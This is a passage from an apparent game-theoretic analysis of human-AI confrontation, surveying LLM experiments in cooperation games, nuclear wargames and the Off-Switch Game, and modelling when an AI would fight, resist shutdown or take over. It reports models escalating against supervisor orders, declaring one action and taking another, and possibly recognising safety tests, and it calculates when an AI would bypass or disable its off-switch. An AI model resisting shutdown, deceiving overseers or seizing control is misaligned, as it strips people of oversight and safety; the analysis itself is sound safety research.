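The preference would have to be fairly strong. With these payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), a player cooperates with a cooperator in the last round only if it values the other player's points more than two thirds as much as its own. An AI that cared that much about the human in the test game would never fight. Even if the human preempted, submitting would be worth 0 + 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 to the AI, and resisting 0.5 + 1 × 2/3 = 1.17. Peace would then be the only equilibrium. (This is not a published result, and neither are the other calculations in this section that use the test game or made-up payoffs.) But Affonso's models were playing for points, and they didn't lose anything they needed by being generous.

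Gemini 3 Pro behaved like a precise and selfish player. It cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10. An observer would learn very little from nine rounds of cooperation about what such a player does when nobody can punish it, as in a successful takeover.

A developer's newer models may also behave quite differently from its older ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. OpenAI's rate fell about eightfold, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall, but that compares GPT-4o Mini with the still smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

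### The same incentives with and without a story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the payoff structure of a known two-player game. In one, a defence minister chooses whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. A model recommends an action for each side separately, and the two recommendations together determine the outcome.

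Fifteen models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios. The table shows how often both sides cooperated in three of the six games. In chicken, each side does best if it attacks while the other backs down, but both do worst if both attack.

| Both sides cooperate | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 97% | 70% |
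| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 95% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 93% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 40% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Random error explains little of this. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on 278 scenarios, 92% of the runs matched the most common outcome for their scenario.

DeepSeek's results in the first two games look like shallow reasoning. Suppose a game of chicken pays 8 for attacking a side that holds back, 4 each if both hold back, 0 for holding back against an attack, and −10 each if both attack. A level-1 player, who expects random play, gets 2 on average by holding back and −1 by attacking, so it holds back. Two such players both hold back, even though each would gain by attacking the other. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each holds back 71% of the time, so both hold back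 only 51% of the time, and they would do so less often in a QRE. In the prisoner's dilemma, a level-1 player attacks.

Another of their experiments supports this reading, at least for some models. Cobben and colleagues added a line to each prompt saying that the other party had promised to take the cooperative action, or had signed a contract to do so. This helped in most games. In chicken, though, the models often attacked a rival they expected to back down, and since both sides had received the same assurance, mutual attacks rose from 6% to 26% with the promise and 38% with the contract. These models had been holding back because they weren't sure what the rival would do, since a strong concern for the rival would have restrained them with or without the assurance.

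Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, almost always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma but does so less often in the assurance game, where cooperation is also in its own interest. This makes sense for a player that cares about the other side, though it would be odd for a selfish one. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always helps the other player. In a typical assurance game from this set, a side that cooperates alone leaves both worse off than if both had played safe, so even a caring player should cooperate only if it expects the other to.

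Removing the stories had the largest effect. Both sides defected in 32% of prisoner's dilemmas with the full scenarios, and in about 91% when Cobben and colleagues showed only the payoffs. So the models can work out that defecting gives a higher payoff, and something in the stories leads them to defect less often. The stories mention people outside the game, such as civilians whom autonomous weapons might kill, and a model may care about them. It may also be playing the role of a responsible official. An experimenter could separate these explanations by presenting the same arms race, with the same consequences, once from the viewpoint of a cautious minister and once from that of a ruthless one.

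A model might also behave well because it recognises a safety test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this, and it flagged 0.34% of samples. Explicit reasoning about the test is therefore unlikely to explain the good behaviour, though a model could recognise a test without writing that it had.

### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

Researchers ran wargames with language models before these benchmarks existed. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. *AI Researchers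 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of twelve newer models, which found that better reasoning didn't remove the danger and that some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

The most detailed study of this kind is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, but half ended well before the deadline because one side had won.

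Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model went through these steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It declared what it intended to do, which the opponent would see only on the next turn.
4. It chose its real action, which could differ from the declaration.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (all-out nuclear war), with 0 for returning to the starting positions. The models didn't see these numbers. Limited nuclear use was at 450, and a threat to destroy cities was at 850. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

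| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the range above 450 includes two actions that are only threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

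No model chose any of the eight actions below 0, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action chosen was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence without conceding anything.

Opponents usually did not de-escalate after a threat. In 285 cases, a model made an explicit threat of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 27% of them. Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figure doesn't establish this, because the other 73% includes cases where the opponent carried on as before as well as cases where it escalated. Judging the effect of threats would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

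Declared intentions predicted actions poorly when the stakes were high. Claude's actions matched its declared intentions 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than them 70% of the time at middle levels. An opponent that treated declarations as truthful, as the usual level-0 receiver does, would have learned to trust Claude at low levels, and that trust would have become dangerous at middle levels.

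### Why the models escalated

The rules account for some of the escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded too, and its only benefit was lighter military losses. Payne compares the structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who cared only about winning would have refused to concede, so the absence of concessions isn't evidence of error or shallow thinking.

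GPT-5.2's choices changed most with the type of game. Its median highest escalation level was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. In one game against Gemini, it acted with restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that certain defeat can overcome this reluctance. The reluctance would be a preference, and would explain why GPT-5.2 stopped short of choosing 1000 even when about to lose. The change under a deadline may need no further explanation, because the other side can't retaliate after the last turn. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in round 10 of Affonso's game can be explained the same way.

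However, the stories changed along with the deadlines. In one deadline scenario, the models are told that failing to strike first means certain destruction. In another, they are told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

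Some of the behaviour looks like role-play. The prompts gave each leader a biography, and one described its leader as "unpredictable", with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Payne reports that Gemini deliberately cultivated an unpredictable image, in the manner of Richard Nixon's "madman theory". But when Gemini explained its behaviour in that role, it repeated the phrase "intuitive with bravado" from the prompt.

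Payne answers the objection that the prompts primed the models to act out the Cold War. Each model played both leaders and kept much the same style in both roles, and the models behaved very differently from one another when given the same briefings. These results are good evidence that the models have dispositions of their own. They don't show how much the briefings raised escalation overall, because an effect shared by all three models wouldn't appear as a difference between them.

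The recorded predictions are the most useful data for a behavioural model because they give the players' beliefs directly. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next actions by 43 points, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude was off by 6. QRE assumes that beliefs are correct, which roughly fits Claude's average but not GPT-5.2's or Gemini's.

Payne fitted neither QRE nor level-k to these games. The code and results are public, so others could, but they would first have to choose a goal for the players. Payne assumes the goal was their state's security, though the code doesn't state this explicitly. An analyst could treat territory as the payoff and estimate a separate penalty for nuclear war. Since the models' predictions were recorded, the analyst could then check whether each action was a good response to the model's prediction, without having to guess its beliefs. With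 only 21 games, any estimate would be rough.

### Advice to a head of state

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), models advise a government on a single decision, with no opponent and no score. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

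In the escalation scenarios, models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The share of responses that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM), and nearly all of these were threats. No model chose to use nuclear force in more than 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, and reached 450 or higher in 64% of Payne's games. Part of the gap between the two studies comes from repetition, because GPT-5.2 made about 20 decisions per game in Payne's study, and a 2% chance at each would give a 33% chance over a game. Payne's figure also includes threats. The scoring and the deadlines probably matter too, so an analyst can't apply a rate of nuclear use from one setting to the other.

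Errors play a larger part here than in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Full agreement would be about this rare even if a model gave its usual answer 84% of the time. But 78% of DeepSeek V3.2's nuclear answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so its high rate of nuclear answers may reflect inconsistency more than a settled willingness to threaten nuclear force.

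Jensen and colleagues also changed which country the model was advising and kept the rest of the scenario the same. The average rate of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference can't be random error, and it is hard to explain by depth of reasoning. The models seem to have drawn on what they know about each country. In a smaller check, for example, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models might have been role-playing, or they might have been making a sensible forecast of what would serve each government, since countries do have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option had less effect. These sentences increased the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

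The fixed list of options also affects what models choose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. In those cases they mostly proposed combinations, such as diplomacy backed by the threat of force.

### What simulations can show

Critics often say that these simulations reward dramatic actions and so reveal little about real decisions. The first part of this criticism applies to Payne's scoring, because the more extreme action gained ground on every turn. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, nobody gains by escalating, and the models were much more restrained.

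Matlin (2026) objects more broadly in *Position* that language models in open-ended wargames often decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so a game may escalate because of how a model judged an ambiguous action. Matlin argues that no such game should influence military planning without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now people should use such games only to find faults in AI systems. The point about judging applies less to Payne's games, where fixed rules determined the results.

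In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that models could replace human players, because even a model that imitated human decisions well wouldn't capture how strange people are. This is a serious problem for predicting what governments will do, but less of one for forecasting human-AI conflict, where one of the players is an AI.

The people who run these studies mostly claim less than their critics suppose. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not aim to show that models behave like leaders or states. In the essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes of wanting to know both what the models did and why. Payne also thinks simulations could become a powerful tool for studying crises, but only after researchers have checked where models do and don't reason like people. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents Jensen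 and colleagues' benchmark, says that AI shouldn't make nuclear decisions and that the benchmark is meant to examine models before they inform real decisions.

These answers are reasonable, but they leave the cause of the escalation open. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players, about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, presents the cause as an open question. Existing studies already use most of the methods needed to answer it, though no single study combines them. Researchers can separate errors, beliefs and preferences in wargames as they do in abstract games, by repeating runs, asking models to state their predictions, and changing the payoffs. Changing the model's role or country while keeping the payoffs the same would also show how much the model is acting a part.

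Even a study that did all of this with two rival states would not cover the situation in the test game. In these experiments, models play for points, recommend actions to others or act as human leaders. Cobben and colleagues note that their benchmark leaves out systems that act for themselves and unequal relationships such as human oversight of an AI. To estimate how an AI would behave in the test game, a researcher would have to put the model in the AI's position, with a human who can shut it down, and make the situation convincing enough that the model doesn't treat it as another story.

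## How people play when the opponent is a machine

Forecasting the test game requires predicting how the human will play as well as how the AI will. The human parameters used so far come from people playing other people. People may expect a machine to behave differently, and they may care less about what happens to it.

### Guessing against chatbots

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, and learned no results until the end. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots.

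Half the students guessed lower against the chatbots, but much of the overall shift came from a few students. Three students chose 0, the equilibrium guess, against people, and 11 did so against the chatbots. Without the zeros, the average guess is 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the chatbots, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

Students who reasoned well in other tasks seem to account for the move to 0. Strong reasoners were those who chose 0 in a two-player version, where 0 can never lose, and responded well both to known guesses and to their own predictions. About 36% of them chose 0 against the chatbots, compared with 10% of the other students. This is suggestive at best, because the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level and the paper gives the group's size as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

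Another weakness is that everyone faced the chatbots last, so some students may have guessed lower because they had thought about the game for longer. In the three sessions where the matching game against people also came late, the gap between the averages was smaller, at about 4 points, and was not significant.

Six of the 11 students who chose 0 against the chatbots explained that the chatbots could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. That reason is strange in this game because the prize is £3 however many people share it.

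Both chatbots guessed 50. Any lower number beats two guesses of 50, so the students who overestimated the chatbots lost nothing. In the test game, however, a wrong belief about the AI can greatly reduce the human's payoff.

### What language models expect of people

Language models may misjudge people too. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, wrote their own prompt, which set out the rules of earlier guessing-game experiments and described the human opponents. They collected 50 answers from each of five models for each version of the game. In Nagel's two-thirds game, where people had averaged 36.7, the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2. (*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* summarises the result as about 18 against 37, but the mean across the five models is 15.6.)

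Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat their competitors as more sophisticated than people do. But a guess below the human average isn't necessarily a mistake, because the winning number is also below that average. The table also shows the best guess for one player against 17 people who guess like the original participants, calculated from the human averages.

| Opponents | Human average | Best guess | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
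| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students of various subjects | 36.7 | 24.0 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 23.3 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

All five models guessed too low against Nagel's students, although the two GPT models were close. Against the economics students, four of the five guessed too high, as if they had underestimated their opponents. Only Llama guessed too low in every row. The models therefore did not consistently overrate people, and any error has to be measured separately for each model and group of opponents.

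The guesses are also hard to interpret as beliefs, because the prompt described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that guessed low could have been imitating a student badly rather than holding a wrong belief about students.

Other studies found that some models reasoned less deeply than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* put language-model agents at levels 0 to 1 in a guessing game, below human participants. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) found that GPT-4 reasoned less deeply than the older GPT-3.5 in the 11–20 game.

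A more direct test is to let people and models compete. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that humans outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed amount of resources among several contests. People could submit different strategies for playing against a field of humans, a field with a few language models, and a field that was half language models.

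### Wrong estimates of depth in a level-k forecast

A level-2 human is someone who thinks the AI is at level 1. So a human who changes their mind about the AI's level also changes their own, even though their reasoning ability stays the same.

In the guessing game, expecting a deeper opponent always means guessing lower. In the test game with a random level 0, the best response alternates from one level to the next, so crediting the AI with one more level can turn trust into preemption or preemption into trust. Knowing that people credit chatbots with extra depth therefore doesn't tell us whether they would be more inclined to trust an AI or to shut it down. (These conclusions and the test-game figures in the rest of this section are calculations from the payoffs, not published results.)

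The same is true of the AI's mistakes. Suppose it overestimates the human's level by one. If the human is at level 1, the AI expects trust and cooperates, and the human shuts it down. If the human is at level 2, the AI expects preemption and fights someone who trusts it.

The human's doubts matter more than the AI's. A human who is sure that the AI is at level 1 or level 2 will preempt if they think there is even a 12% chance that it is at level 2. An AI with the same uncertainty about the human fights only if it is more than 80% sure that the human is at level 1.

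In a cognitive hierarchy model, believing that AIs reason more deeply can make a human more trusting, because a level-2 human stops preempting once they think the average level among AIs is above 3.5.

The test game has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one, so the students who expected the chatbots to play the equilibrium would also need to know which one. The belief that machines are cooperative could decide the outcome in this game, although it made little sense in the guessing game. An analyst would probably learn more by asking people how likely they think the AI is to fight than how deeply they think it reasons.

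### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked people directly whether they expected the other side to cooperate. In their main experiments, online participants played a game once for money against a person or an AI whose choices copied those of earlier human players. The participants knew which kind of opponent they had.

One of the games was the trust game, in which the first player can either end the game, giving each side 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each side 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

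| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Assurance game | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from other people, so distrust doesn't explain these gaps. In the trust game, the second player already knew that the first had cooperated, but was still much more likely to take everything from an AI than from a person. In another game, people who had exploited a kind partner reported less guilt if the partner was an AI.

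We can read this as a difference in payoffs. With these point values, a selfish second player takes the 100, and a player who also values the other side's points shares only if each of those points is worth at least 43% as much to them as one of their own. Three quarters of participants acted as if they valued a person's points that much, but only a third did so with an AI.

In the assurance game, the difference was small and not statistically significant, because taking advantage of a cooperative partner would have lowered a player's own earnings. This is encouraging if a confrontation with an AI is an assurance game. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, as Salib and Goldstein assume, the results suggest that estimates from games between people overstate how often humans would cooperate with an AI.

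Indifference to the AI could still make people quicker to preempt in the test game. A selfish human preempts if the chance of a fight is above 11%. A human who valued the AI's payoff 43% as much as their own would preempt only above 23%, because shutting down a cooperative system would also lower the AI's payoff, which they care about.

This indifference may not be universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the American results for the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with those of 600 people in Japan. The Japanese participants cooperated with the AI as much as with people, although the researchers had predicted that they would exploit it too, perhaps less than the Americans did. They also felt much the same about exploiting the AI as about exploiting a person. A forecast based on American participants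 might therefore be wrong for an authority elsewhere.

Telling people they are facing a machine can change how they play in repeated games too. Karpus and colleagues cite experiments in which algorithms learned to establish cooperation with people, but the cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing with a machine.

### People who weigh losses more heavily

Another way to model the human side is to change the value the model assigns to each outcome. Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, assumes that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. With the usual parameters, a gain of *x* is worth *x*<sup>0.88</sup> and a loss of *x* is worth −2.25*x*<sup>0.88</sup>, so a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain. People also give small probabilities too much weight, treating a 1% chance of a loss roughly as if it were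 4%.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) paired simulated humans of this kind, not real people, with AI agents that learn to maximise their average payoff. Some of the simulated humans knew the payoffs from the start, and others had to learn them. Each pairing played 50,000 rounds. Most pairings defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither the AIs nor the simulated humans that had to learn the payoffs had a clear overall advantage.

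The most alarming result came from chicken, in which two informed humans attacked every time and got −10 each. The cause is the rule that informed humans assume the opponent will respond in the best way to whatever they do. Each therefore attacks, expecting the other to back down. Players who weighed gains and losses equally would do the same under this rule, so the result doesn't come from their attitude to losses. In the test game, the same rule leads to peace, because each side expects trust and cooperation to lead to each other.

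Attitudes to loss matter in the test game if the human is unsure what the AI will do. With the usual parameters and a reference point of 0, the human preempts if the chance of a fight is above about 1.4%, compared with 11% for a human who just maximises the expected payoff. To keep the chance of a fight below these thresholds, an AI that expected trust would need a precision (λ) of about 2.1 in the first case and 1.04 in the second. The result depends on the reference point, which nobody has measured for a decision like this.

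### Leaving the off-switch to someone who makes mistakes

So far, the human's errors have mattered mainly because they give the AI a reason to fear preemption. They also affect whether an AI that wants to help has reason to accept human control. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model an AI that wants whatever is good for the human but isn't sure what that is. The AI has a plan worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative, and the game goes as follows:

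1. The AI can carry out the plan at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the plan and wait.
2. If it waits, the human either allows the plan, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the AI off, for a payoff of 0.

Both sides receive the same payoff. A human who makes no errors allows the plan only if it is good for them, so waiting for the human's decision filters out bad plans. The AI therefore never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. In Saklakov's model, by contrast, shutdown is a fixed risk that gives the AI no information about whether its plan is good.

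Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human make errors according to the logit formula. The human allows the plan with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ*U*)),

where λ is the human's precision (the paper uses β = 1/λ).

Suppose the plan is worth either 2 or −2, and the AI is 75% sure that it is worth 2. Acting at once yields 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 on average. Waiting for a human who makes no errors yields 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the AI gains 0.5 by leaving the decision to the human. A human with a λ of 1 makes the right choice 88% of the time. Waiting then yields 0.75 × 0.88 × 2 − 0.25 × 0.12 × 2, or about 1.26, and the gain falls to 0.26.

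| Human's λ | Human decides correctly | Gain from waiting, AI 75% sure | Gain from waiting, AI 95% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 73% | −0.04 | −0.44 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.50 | −0.90 |

In this example, the AI does better by waiting only if the human's chance of being right is higher than the chance the AI gives its own plan of being good. An AI that is 75% sure of its plan waits for anyone whose λ is above about 0.55, while one that is 95% sure waits only if the person's λ is at least 1.47. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so offering the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible.

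They also derive a general formula for an AI whose estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value, and a correction means the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is what the AI gains because the human's decisions depend on whether the plan is good. The second is what the AI would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random.

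Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI is less useful if it is more unsure about what people want than the evidence justifies, especially when it has many actions to choose from. However, an AI with too little doubt becomes hard to correct.

The AI acts on its own estimate of the human's errors, which may be wrong. In the example, an AI that is 75% sure would do better to wait for a human with a λ of 2. But if it believes that the human's λ is below 0.55, it will bypass them, even though it is trying to help. Overestimating people's judgement would make the AI easier to switch off in this game, though a good plan would sometimes be lost.

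Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the human's decision the AI's only source of information about *U*. If the AI could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the plan was good, and then decide, it would get 1.5 minus the utility lost in finding out. It would prefer this to waiting for a human with a λ of 1 if that loss was less than about 0.24. Potapov mentions later work that extends the game to cases where the AI and the human have different private information, which is more realistic for an AI that knows more than its overseers.

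The most important assumption is that the AI wants what the human wants. In the test game, however, the AI has its own payoffs and gets 0 if it submits to preemption, whether or not the human was right to shut it down. Human judgement would therefore be useless as a guide to the AI's goals, and the AI would have no reason to leave the switch alone even if the human never made a mistake.

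## From measurements to a forecast and a choice of policy

Because the models disagree and their parameters vary by game and by player, a forecast has to be a range. One way to produce it combines the methods described so far:

1. Write down every game that could plausibly describe the conflict, such as the test game and a version in which a takeover pays the AI 4, so that fighting is dominant.
2. Choose a range for each payoff, and a range of λ and τ for each side, using experiments with people and with the AI system itself. Convert each λ to the units of the payoff table.
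3. Solve every combination. If one has both a peaceful and a conflict solution, keep both.
4. Weight the results by how plausible each game is and how well each model has predicted behaviour in other games.
5. Report the range, then change one assumption at a time to see which ones move it most.

The average alone can mislead. If half the weight is on a solution with 98% peace and half on one with almost none, the average is about 49%, which neither solution predicts.

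### Scoring the models

To find the weights, the analyst tests each model on games held back from the fitting, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did. These should be whole games, because extra rounds of a game used in the fitting only show that the model can reproduce what it was fitted to.

A common score is the average log-likelihood per choice, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. Suppose a model predicts that an AI will fight in 10% of runs of a new game, and the AI fights in 12 of 100. The model scores −0.37. Guessing 50% scores −0.69, and predicting the AI's average rate from earlier games, say 30%, scores −0.46. A model that assumes perfect play might predict that the AI never fights, which scores minus infinity. Adding a 1% error rate raises its score only to −0.56. A behavioural model improves the forecast only if it scores better than the AI's average rate from earlier games.

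A policy usually works by changing a payoff, so some of the test games should differ in exactly that payoff. Holt and Palfrey's experiment shows the need for this, because Nash equilibrium predicted attackers' behaviour almost perfectly in one version of their game but got the effect of a stronger attack wrong.

### Better defences

Suppose the human authority invests in defences, such as offline backups and power systems that people can run by hand. If the AI attacks while the human trusts it, the human now gets −1 instead of −7. (This and the other test-game results below are calculations from the payoffs, not published findings.)

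The defences leave both pure Nash equilibria in place for perfect players. The human still does better to trust an AI that cooperates (3 against 2) and to preempt one that fights (1 against −1). But the defences make peace the risk-dominant equilibrium, a change an analyst would miss by only listing the equilibria.

Under QRE with λ = 1 for both sides, preemption falls from 99% to 48% and fighting from 62% to 31%. The chance of peace rises from 0.4% to 35%. The human can now tolerate a 33% chance of a fight, up from 11%, so the AI's occasional errors no longer set off the spiral of fear.

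The table shows the chance of peace under six versions of the models, with random level-0 players.

| Model | Without the defences | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QRE, λ = 0.5 | 7% | 27% |
| QRE, λ = 1 | 0.4% | 35% |
| QRE, λ = 2 | almost 0% | 82% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 0.73 | 18% | 31% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 2 | 2% | 22% |
| Level-k, same shares as τ = 2 | 25% | 25% |

With equal weights, the forecast rises from 9% to 37%. Level-k predicts no effect, as it did when a takeover left the human with −2. Once the precision λ passes about 2.35, conflict becomes possible again, because the game with better defences then has a conflict solution as well as a peaceful one. At λ = 2.5, however, the players end up in conflict only if they start out expecting preemption at least 83% of the time, compared with 45% without the defences.

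Misplaced trust becomes more common along with peace. At λ = 1, the chance that the AI attacks a trusting human rises from 0.6% to 16%. The human's average payoff still rises, from 1.34 to 1.72, because each attack does much less harm. But if the authority believes in defences that don't work, and the AI expects it to act on that belief, the human's average payoff falls to 0.75.

The choice of game can even reverse the conclusion. If the AI's payoff from a takeover is 4, the same defences lower the human's average payoff at λ = 1 from 1.33 to 1.08. Preempting is still the right choice in that game, but the defences reduce how much the human loses by trusting, so under the logit formula the human mistakenly trusts 28% of the time instead of 1%. An authority deciding whether to build the defences would therefore need to know what the AI gains from a takeover more than it would need a precise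 λ.

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) is a close parallel in the theory of war. It studies the two motives that Clifton calls greed and fear. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, only greed determines whether peace can last. If they have very accurate but slightly different estimates, fear matters too, and peace lasts only if it is risk-dominant. Players make no errors in this model, yet it also implies that the harm from a surprise attack can decide between peace and war.

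In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008), the same economists warn that defences can undermine peace, because a shield against surprise attack also protects an aggressor from retaliation. They find that defensive weapons on one side tend to have this effect when the players are patient, unless the weapons help the victim of a surprise attack far more than they help in other fighting. An alliance that assists a country only if it was attacked first always helps preserve peace when the sides are unsure of each other, provided that outsiders can tell who started the war.

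The test game shows a milder version of this problem. If the defences also raise the human's payoff from 1 to 2 for preempting an AI that resists, the chance of peace at λ = 1 is 20% instead of 35%. Backups that limit the damage from an attack are therefore better for peace than equipment that also makes it safer to strike first. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) likewise find that states do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is then hard and deterring an attack takes few weapons.

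### Other policies

The next table compares changes to the original test game. Where QRE has two solutions, it gives both.

| Change | Perfect play | Peace, λ = 1 | AI attacks a trusting human, λ = 1 | Peace, λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | peace or conflict | 0.4% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| Better defences | peace or conflict | 35% | 16% | 82% |
| A takeover costs the AI 1 more | peace or conflict | 0.4% | 0.7% | 86% or almost 0% |
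| All fighting costs the AI 1 more | peace | 13% | 5% | 87% |
| Peace pays each side 1 more | peace or conflict | 0.6% | 1% | 98% or almost 0% |
| Human can't preempt | peace | 88% | 12% | 98% |

**A lower payoff from confrontation.** Reducing the AI's payoff from a takeover has almost no effect at λ = 1, because an AI that expects preemption isn't choosing between a takeover and peace. But it lowers the precision needed for a peaceful solution from about 2.1 to 1.5, which doesn't show up in an analysis of the pure equilibria. If the AI's payoff from resisting preemption is reduced too, perfect players always keep the peace. Noise weakens this result considerably. At λ = 1, the AI still fights 28% of the time, though it never gains by doing so, and the human preempts 82% of the time.

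Making war more destructive for both sides is a riskier way to deter it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that more destructive weapons always deter war if both sides know exactly what peace is worth. Otherwise, such weapons can make war more likely, because they also make a surprise attack worse for its victim. They suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war while semi-automatic guns have fuelled it.

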